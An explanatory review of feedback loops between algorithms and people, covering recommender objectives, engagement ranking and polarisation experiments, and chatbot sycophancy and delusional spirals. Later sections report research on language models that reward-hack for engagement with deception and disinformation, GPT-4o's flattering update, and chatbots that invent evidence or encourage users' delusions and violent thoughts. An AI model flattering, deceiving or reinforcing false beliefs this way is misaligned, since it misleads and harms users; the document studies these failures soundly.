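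To calculate this, the developer chooses a default, such as random recommendations or no change, and predicts how the person's preferences would develop under it. The developer then scores the system's plan as if the person's preferences had followed that prediction. For the left-wing reader, suppose her click rate on left-wing articles stays at 40% under the default. Starting with seven right-wing articles now scores 0.7 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9, compared with 12 for serving left-wing articles throughout, so the system no longer gains by annoying her.

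The system can still respond to changes that it did not plan. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long path for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take the short path for a reward of 10. If the agent is scored as if the person stayed on the path, it takes the long way. But if one of its occasional random moves pushes the person in, it then takes the short path. A recommender with such an objective wouldn't try to change a reader's opinion, but if it changed one by accident, it would recommend items to suit the new opinion.

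In the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues, path-specific objectives reduced the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and three defaults worked about equally well. But interests still drifted, because readers became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change those interests therefore makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless.

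The method also requires knowledge that is hard to get. No experiment can measure an action's effect over more than one step with one causal route removed, so the developer needs a simulation or strong assumptions. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues protected readers' interests but not their loyalty to the service, so the recommenders still gained from attracting the more predictable readers, and the audience changed about as fast as before.

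## Engagement as a stand-in for what people value

A recommender with no incentive to change people can still serve them badly if it optimises the wrong thing. Most platforms rank posts and videos by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes.

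Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a developer optimises in place of what people really want. People click both on impulse and after thought, and the log records both kinds of click in the same way. When a system is trained on such a log, the feedback loop can be stable and still settle on a feed that users regret.

### A viewer in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can happen even when a platform wants to make its users happy. The platform observes only what people do, so it takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users. In the model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its judgement as what the user really wants.

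Suppose a viewer is watching videos that are each worth v to system 2 on average, and W is the value of whatever else she could have done with the time spent on each one. After each video she remains interested with probability q. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her. But with probability p a video appeals to system 1, and she automatically watches the next one. Otherwise she can leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness", as with potato chips.

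While she is interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. She then watches another p/(1 − p) on average and loses W on each. So

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the average benefit would be negative, the user, deciding with system 2, doesn't open the app. In the following example, watching a video gains the user 1.5 and loses them 1.

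| Content | p | q | Videos per session | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.857 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish | 0.667 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.714 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions are the same length in the second and third rows, although the viewer gains seven times as much in the second. If the platform can change only moreishness, it will keep raising p, because every increase lengthens her sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the setting with the longest sessions always leaves her with no benefit. If p goes slightly higher, she quits altogether, which the platform would not expect after seeing engagement rise at every earlier step.

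Moreish content can be good for her. Suppose content that appeals more to system 1 is also more valuable to system 2, with v = 1.5 + 0.8p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, her sessions grow from 5 videos to 6 and her benefit grows from 2.5 to 3.5. As p rises further, her sessions grow to almost 11 videos while her benefit falls to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only up to p = 0.5, and session lengths don't show where that point is.

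A browser add-on built by a well-meaning outsider would have the same problem if it reranked the feed by the user's past activity. Features such as autoplay are also hard to judge in isolation. Kleinberg and colleagues compare them to a party host who automatically refills the bowls, which is fine for salad, but guests may not want it for chips.

The viewer's one safeguard in the model is that she correctly predicts how a visit will turn out on average. A real person who underestimates how long she will stay could end up worse off than if she had never opened the app. The model also leaves out changes in the viewer's tastes. System 2 is not always the better judge either, since someone who planned to work all evening may be glad, even on reflection, that an impulse led her to a good film.

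*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* extends the argument to whole platforms. Functional misalignment is a structural mismatch between what algorithms optimise and what people want, need or value. It is "functional" because the system works as its designers intended. The paper argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgements, so a program trained to predict behaviour learns them best. Retraining then reinforces these reactions, which leads to hostility between groups, envy and distress across millions of users.

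More data and better predictions therefore don't solve the problem. This fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where a platform could predict every session length perfectly and still not know whether it was helping users. The paper's claims about society are less secure. It acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes mental health problems. It also attributes political polarisation to algorithms that amplify hostility, but experiments on real feeds have tested this claim with mixed results.

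### Creators who write for the ranking

So far we have assumed a fixed supply of videos, but creators respond to whatever the platform promotes. Suppose a post's value to a reader is its quality minus its clickbait, and she ignores any post that would leave her worse off. A post's engagement is its quality plus its clickbait. Each unit of quality takes the creator an hour of work, while adding clickbait takes no work.

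A creator with three hours can make a post of quality 3 and add 3 units of clickbait, for an engagement of 6. A creator with one hour can make a post with 1 unit of each, for an engagement of 2. The ranking puts the better post first, but its reader gains nothing, because the clickbait cancels the benefit. Neither creator would do better by changing only their own post, so this outcome is an equilibrium.

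Quality and clickbait rise together here because a post needs quality to keep readers from ignoring it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) analyses a fuller game between creators, reaches the same conclusion and finds the same correlation in Twitter data. It also shows that making clickbait harder to produce can lower the average quality of what people read. In the example, if each unit of clickbait takes half an hour, three hours of work produce only 2 units of each, so quality falls from 3 to 2 and the reader still gains nothing.

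Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending at random. If recommendations are random, creators have no reason to add clickbait, so a modest post of quality 1, written for its own sake, would still benefit its reader. In the fuller game, ranking by engagement also produces less engagement than ranking by quality would, so a platform that could measure quality would have a commercial reason to rank by it.

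### Language models that write for engagement

Language models can also adapt to what an audience rewards without being retrained. Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, found that when a language model with fixed parameters refined posts for engagement, it also made them more toxic. A developer who checked only the model's first drafts could therefore miss the added toxicity.

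Training on an audience's reactions can have similar results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences in three settings.

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

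This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The percentages are relative to each model's starting rate, so the largest, 188.6%, is hard to interpret without knowing that rate. It could mean a rise from 1 post in 100 containing disinformation to about 3, or from 10 in 100 to about 29. The audiences were simulated, and real readers may be better or worse at noticing a false claim.

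What a model learns depends on what its audience rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chat model to earn "Love" reactions from its users. Its replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. The developers hypothesize that the new tone makes people use the model more. This change is much milder than disinformation, but it doesn't show that the replies were as accurate as before.

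Toxicity may not usually increase engagement either. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines a social network of language-model agents. Agents that posted toxic content received more likes, views and comments on average than agents that didn't. But 80% of the toxic agents received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% received far more on their toxic ones. If each agent learned from the engagement on its own posts, most of the toxic agents would have a slight incentive to become less toxic, and a fifth would have a strong incentive to become more toxic.

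### What engagement ranking selects

Research on real feeds has to distinguish between ranking's effects on what people see, how they feel in the moment, and their attitudes, because ranking can change one without changing the next.

To study the first two, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary.

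| Rating | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

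In Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. But participants in the audit only slightly preferred its tweets to the chronological ones overall, and they liked its political tweets less. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this kind of gap, although the audit can't establish that impulse causes it.

Milli and colleagues simulated an obvious remedy, ranking by what people say they want, by choosing the ten tweets that each participant rated highest out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, and they made readers happier. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other side. So a feed can match a reader's stated preferences even if her political opponents, or she herself on reflection, would object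 to it. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this side effect. However, with only about twenty tweets to choose from, the simulation may not show what a platform could achieve with millions.

Ranking also changes whose posts people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that participants would see under each of X's (formerly Twitter's) two feed settings in 2023, ranked and chronological. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed had 58% fewer posts by news organisations, 27% more by political activists, 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones.

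### Experiments on attitudes

The largest experiments on attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and measured attitudes for up to three months. People used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. Related experiments reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertising, and also found no effect on political attitudes.

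Liu and colleagues (2025) tested YouTube-style recommendations and concluded that short-term exposure to a filter bubble has limited effects on polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) groups this work with studies of simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Three later experiments did find effects on real feeds. Gauthier and colleagues switched X's ranking on or off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under another title. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on three platforms. All three measured affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing party rather than disagreement with its policies. Researchers often measure it by asking people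 to rate how warmly they feel towards each party, from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Main effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, for 7 days after a 3-day baseline | fewer hostile political posts, or more | warmth towards the other party up 2.1 points, or down 2.5 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, for about 7 weeks | ranking switched on, or off | policy and news opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative when switched on; no detectable change when switched off |
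| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to 6 months | five rankings that favour constructive or informative posts | polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations |

Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and about one in ten posts in participants' feeds did. For some participants, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. For others, it added extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

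In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more. A survey after the experiment showed no difference in emotions, but it did show the change in warmth towards the other party. The two changes in warmth were similar in size, even though one treatment altered exposure about four times as much as the other. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.15 to 4.06 points for the increase and 0.17 to 4.79 for the decrease. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

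Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chronological or ranked feed, regardless of which they had used before. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed became more conservative on several issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and affective polarisation didn't detectably change. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

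Each of Stray and colleagues' five rankings changed people's feeds on all three platforms at once. Two favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third promoted posts that defied political stereotypes, a fourth favoured political posts likely to interest both parties, and the fifth added news from credible outlets. All five were estimated to reduce polarisation, but only the ranking that also demoted outrage and the one that added news had statistically significant effects individually. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Empathy, well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence didn't detectably change.

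The effects on engagement were also small. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's own ranking therefore wasn't maximising the time these people spent there, and a platform may be able to reduce hostility without losing business. But participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with added news and with posts that defied stereotypes, so users won't necessarily prefer a feed that improves relations between groups.

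### Why the results differ

Some of the results conflict less than they seem to. The Meta experiment found no change in attitudes when ranking was switched off, and neither did Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. The X experiment found an effect only when ranking was switched on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. Those who were new to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The list of followed accounts preserves the ranking's influence, so switching the ranking off doesn't undo it. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from others in ways that the researchers couldn't measure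 and that could also produce the asymmetry.

The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. A chronological feed replaces much of the content at once. On X, it showed people more news, less entertainment and fewer posts from activists, and the effects of these changes could partly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only hostile political posts. They also excluded people with few political posts in their feeds, who made up about a quarter of those screened and would probably have responded less.

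Some attitudes may also be easier to change than others. An opinion about a recent criminal investigation may shift within weeks, while party loyalty may have lasted for decades. The platform and the date matter too. X promoted conservative posts in 2023, but another platform might promote both sides equally, or X might change its ranking during a study without telling anyone.

Many experiments are too small to detect effects of the size that Stray and colleagues report. An experiment would need about 17,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Surveying people beforehand reduces this number, but it often remains large. Gauthier and colleagues describe their finding of no effect on partisanship and polarisation as precise. Judging by the p-value they report for switching ranking on, the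 margin of error is between 0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations either way, so their result is compatible with an effect as large as the 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found.

### Small effects and slow loops

The simplest reading of this evidence is that ranking has only a small effect on political attitudes, two points on a 100-point scale. Polarisation changes slowly, which is why Piccardi and colleagues can equate their effects to at least three years' change. Stray and colleagues put the average rise in the US at about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades, and much of that rise must have other causes, because Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016. People also choose much of what they see. Milli and colleagues cite research on YouTube in which users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Feed design is also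 not an especially strong way to reduce hostility. A review that Stray and colleagues cite found that other interventions, mostly one-off, reduced it by an average of 5.4 points, though those effects may not last.

The effects may be larger than those measured in these experiments, which cover only part of the loop. They miss slow drift, for example. Suppose each week of a certain feed moves a person's attitude by 2 points, and she keeps a fraction r of the shift she had accumulated by the week before. Her total shift settles at 2/(1 − r), which is 2 points if nothing carries over, 4 if half does and 20 if nine-tenths does. A one-week experiment would find 2 points in every case.

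The six-month experiment is some evidence that the effect doesn't build up strongly over time, since it was no larger than in the seven-day experiment. Stray and colleagues think they measured the lasting effect, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But the comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different rankings and measured polarisation differently. Stray and colleagues also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing. And undoing years of drift may take longer than six months.

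Past ranking also affected the baseline in the audit by Milli and colleagues. The audit compared ranked tweets with recent ones from accounts that people already followed, and the ranking had influenced which accounts those were. Creators may also have learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking promoted them, which would make the chronological timeline angrier too. The audit therefore measures what ranking adds today, which may be less than its total effect over the years.

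Experiments can also miss the effect that users have on each other. If a calmer feed leads someone to share calmer posts, her friends' feeds become calmer too, and they may then share calmer posts with her. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people captures almost none of this. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that less polarised users like and share less polarising content, so they expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect. The difference could be small, however. If each trip round the loop returned a tenth of the change that went into it, the total effect would be about 11% larger than in the experiment.

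The experiments also don't measure how creators would adapt, because politicians and journalists won't change how they write for 9,000 people with a browser extension. If a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, creators would have a reason to respond. Stray and colleagues expect them to produce more constructive posts, which would strengthen the effect. But creators could also learn which phrases a classifier scores as compassionate and add them to the same hostile posts, much as they add clickbait now. Which response becomes more common would depend partly on whether imitating a constructive post takes less effort than writing one.

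## Amplification of belief between a person and a chatbot

A chatbot writes each reply for one user, seconds after she has said what she thinks, whereas a feed selects posts that other people wrote, usually without her in mind. Suppose she tells the chatbot that a colleague may be leaving her out of meetings. It replies that this sounds hurtful and lists signs of deliberate exclusion. She recognises two of them and begins her next message with "now that I know he's doing it on purpose". Her stronger claim and the chatbot's earlier agreement are now part of the conversation, so the chatbot may agree more firmly this time.

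The fast loop between a person and a chatbot needs no retraining and can happen within an evening. A slower loop involves users' ratings. If a user gives an agreeable reply a thumbs up and the developer trains the next model on such ratings, that model will be more agreeable to everyone. The slow loop thus affects how strongly the fast one reinforces beliefs in later conversations.

Dohnány and colleagues, in *Technological folie à deux* (2026), call the fast loop bidirectional belief amplification. In their account, a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's cognitive biases reinforce each other, while the user grows more attached to the chatbot and more isolated from people. Researchers can fairly easily test one part of this account, whether people pick up a bias from an AI system they work with.

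### From a small bias to a larger one

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this link in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.34 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

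Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements. It classified 65% of new arrays as "more sad", a bias of 15 percentage points, up from 3 in the judgements. The network amplified the bias because the judgements were noisy, matching the true answer only 63% of the time. If labels are pure noise and 53% of them are "sad", the best strategy for predicting them is to answer "sad" every time, and a network trained on such labels did so. When the labels were accurate apart from the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

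New participants then judged 300 arrays. After each judgement they saw the network's answer and could change their own. The important measure was their first answer to each array, before they saw the network's. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network and 56.3% on average while working with it, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

Other groups saw answers from people who had studied the original judgements. Those people chose "more sad" 55% of the time, so, unlike the network, they had not amplified the bias. Glickman and Sharot also told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, or that a person's answers came from an AI.

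| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Cohen's d | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 0.84 | 33% |
| AI | a person | 3.9 points | 0.49 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 0.29 | 32% |
| People | a person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 0.10 | 11% |

The label strongly affected whether people gave way in a disagreement. Both the label and the answers affected what they learned over time.

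In the second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, another overestimated by about 25 points, and a third made errors of the same average size in both directions. The biased algorithm raised participants' own bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28), while the noisy one had no significant effect. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (d = 0.32). In follow-ups with 50 people each, longer exposure to one algorithm produced larger effects (d = 0.72 for the bias and 0.64 for the improvement). Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

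The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. When asked for photos of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these images. They chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The difference between the two groups' changes had an effect size of d = 0.46.

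In the face experiment, the network was trained on answers with a 3-point bias, and the bias of the people who then used it reached about 11 points by the last block. This suggests a gain of more than 3 for one trip round the loop. But the bias passed from one group of people to a network and then to a different group. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the second group's answers, so the effect of a second trip is unknown. They also leave open how long the bias lasts. Some damping exists, because when participants worked alone at the start, their small initial bias disappeared within a few blocks.

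The network also gave the same answer whatever the participant thought, whereas a chatbot's bias can shift to match the user's opinion. This makes the bias harder for the user to notice and more likely to strengthen what she already believes.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found larger language models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones did. Sharma and colleagues then found sycophancy in five AI assistants.

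The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, in which a developer collects people's ratings of replies, or their choices between pairs of replies, and trains the model to produce what they prefer. Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply, and that models trained to predict those preferences often score such a reply higher too. Preference training would then reward agreement even if nobody intended it to.

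Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether sycophancy begins in preference training. They used three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of instructions and good responses. The third stage is preference training, and two of the models then had a fourth, which rewards answers a program can check. The table averages the three models' scores.

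| What counts as sycophantic | After text prediction | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| siding with the opinion the user has stated | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| validating users, avoiding direct guidance or accepting their premises | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training changed each average by no more than 4 points. It raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the increase in the third row came from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also found that the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy inside the models were in the fine-tuning data. They conclude that developers' choices of data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do.

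This is good evidence against treating preference training as the only source. But people's preferences could also have influenced the fine-tuning examples, since someone who writes an ideal reply may write an agreeable one. The three models also learned from fixed sets of preferences rather than continuing ratings by their own users, so the results don't show what happens when a developer trains on those ratings.

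### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness and safety. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

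OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI responded to this behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

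OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. But the test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on such ratings, so success in the test was weak evidence that the model served its users well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Its release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

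The account fits the slow loop, but it comes from the company responsible and includes no measurements. The update combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI also intervened after one cycle of the loop, so no one could see whether further training on ratings would have made the model even more agreeable.

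*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. In the study, sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, but increased their trust in the chatbot and their preference for it. If people come to prefer agreement after receiving it, their later ratings would reward it more. Williams and colleagues also found in experiments that training on simulated users' ratings can teach a chatbot to encourage harmful plans.

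### Testing newer models

Developers have since tried to reduce sycophancy directly. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the system card for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, describes a reward signal for this purpose. How well such measures work depends on what a test counts as sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' final models scored from 43% to 94% across the three tests. These percentages also need different baselines. A model that ignored the user's opinion and chose between two options at random would still agree with her about half the time, whereas a model that never dropped a correct answer would score zero on the first test.

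*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the public app and the interface that software developers use, and found that sycophancy differed between the two. A score from the developers' interface may therefore not describe what an ordinary user encounters. This is plausible because OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours by changing a system prompt.

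Tests of single replies can't measure the fast loop. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes SYCON Bench, which instead measures how soon and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure. *SPINE* (2026) also tests sycophancy over many turns. Both tests measure the user's effect on the chatbot. To measure the chatbot's effect on the user in turn, researchers need either a model of the user or records of real conversations.

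### How a rational user can go wrong

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model the user as someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence. One of their examples is a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model, they are safe. Each round has four steps:

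1. The user states an opinion, choosing "dangerous" with a probability equal to her current confidence that vaccines are dangerous.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, say news headlines. If vaccines are safe, each headline is reassuring with probability 3/5 and worrying with probability 2/5. If they are dangerous, these probabilities are reversed.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, inventing the headline if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two at random.
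4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot picked the headline at random.

A worrying headline is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. A reassuring headline divides the odds by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, one worrying headline takes her to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Once she has heard 12 more worrying headlines than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this level of confidence in the false belief a catastrophic delusional spiral.

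The feedback comes from step 1. As she becomes more confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so more often, and a sycophantic chatbot then supplies worrying headlines more often. The table gives the chance that the next headline is worrying. It includes a second kind of sycophant, which also flatters with probability π but can report only true headlines.

| Her confidence that vaccines are dangerous | Impartial chatbot | Sycophant that can invent headlines, π = 0.8 | Sycophant limited to true headlines, π = 0.8 |
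|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 40% |
| 70% | 40% | 64% | 48% |
| 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |

Her beliefs tend to move towards the truth when the chance is below 50% and away from it when the chance is above 50%. With the inventing sycophant, the tipping point is 52.5% confidence, so a single worrying headline at the start takes her past it. An early reassuring headline would probably have left her confident of the truth. The chatbot does not aim to convince her of either view.

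Limiting the chatbot to true headlines moves the tipping point to 76%, which protects her much better but not completely. Even though vaccines are safe, at least one of two headlines is worrying 64% of the time, so the chatbot can often support her fears without inventing anything.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common even when π was 0.1. When π was 1, half of the users spiralled. A chatbot that invented headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often. Comparing it with the chatbot that agreed with users separates the effect of agreement from the effect of false information.

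They then made the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She estimated π from its replies while also updating her view of vaccines. This made spirals much rarer, though they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range, the chatbot agreed so consistently that she learned to discount what it said. The informed user was more vulnerable to the chatbot that reported only true headlines than to the one that invented them, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

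The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" is therefore correct but could mislead. The first user calculates perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. For the informed user, a standard theorem about evidence caps the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false view at 1 in 99, provided her initial uncertainty about π matches the range of chatbots that people meet. Most of the danger in the model comes from people who trust an agreeable chatbot too much, but even a small increase in risk could affect many people if hundreds of millions use chatbots.

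The model also omits things that matter in real life. Its user has no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult, and she treats every headline as new evidence, when a real person might notice that the chatbot was repeating itself. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π at 50% to 70% in leading chatbots, but those come from a test of whether chatbots change an answer when a user objects, which is different from choosing evidence to suit the user's opinion.

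### Inside the conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from chat logs donated by 19 users who felt harmed by chatbots. Many of these users came from a support group. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

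The sycophancy figure has no comparison group, so it could be just as high in ordinary, harmless conversations. Moore and colleagues also found that messages about romance or the chatbot's sentience were more common in longer conversations. They point out that such messages might prolong a conversation or result from its length.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined who influenced whom, using what appear to be largely the same logs. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of another. Influence could follow four paths, and it faded at its own rate on each. The half-life below is the number of messages the influenced party sent before the influence fell by half.

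| Path of influence | Initial strength | Half-life in messages | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Strength and accumulated influence are in log-odds, where 1.09 means about three times the odds of a delusional message. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longer and had a much larger total effect. A chatbot that stopped echoing the user might therefore still continue a delusion from its own earlier messages, so sycophancy, which most public discussion blames for the spirals, may not fully explain them. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad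 reply.

A model with all four paths fitted the logs significantly better than one without the path from chatbot to user, so the chatbot's messages helped predict the user's later messages beyond what her own earlier ones predicted. This result doesn't show that the chatbot changed her beliefs, because something outside the conversation, such as several nights without sleep, could affect both sides of it.

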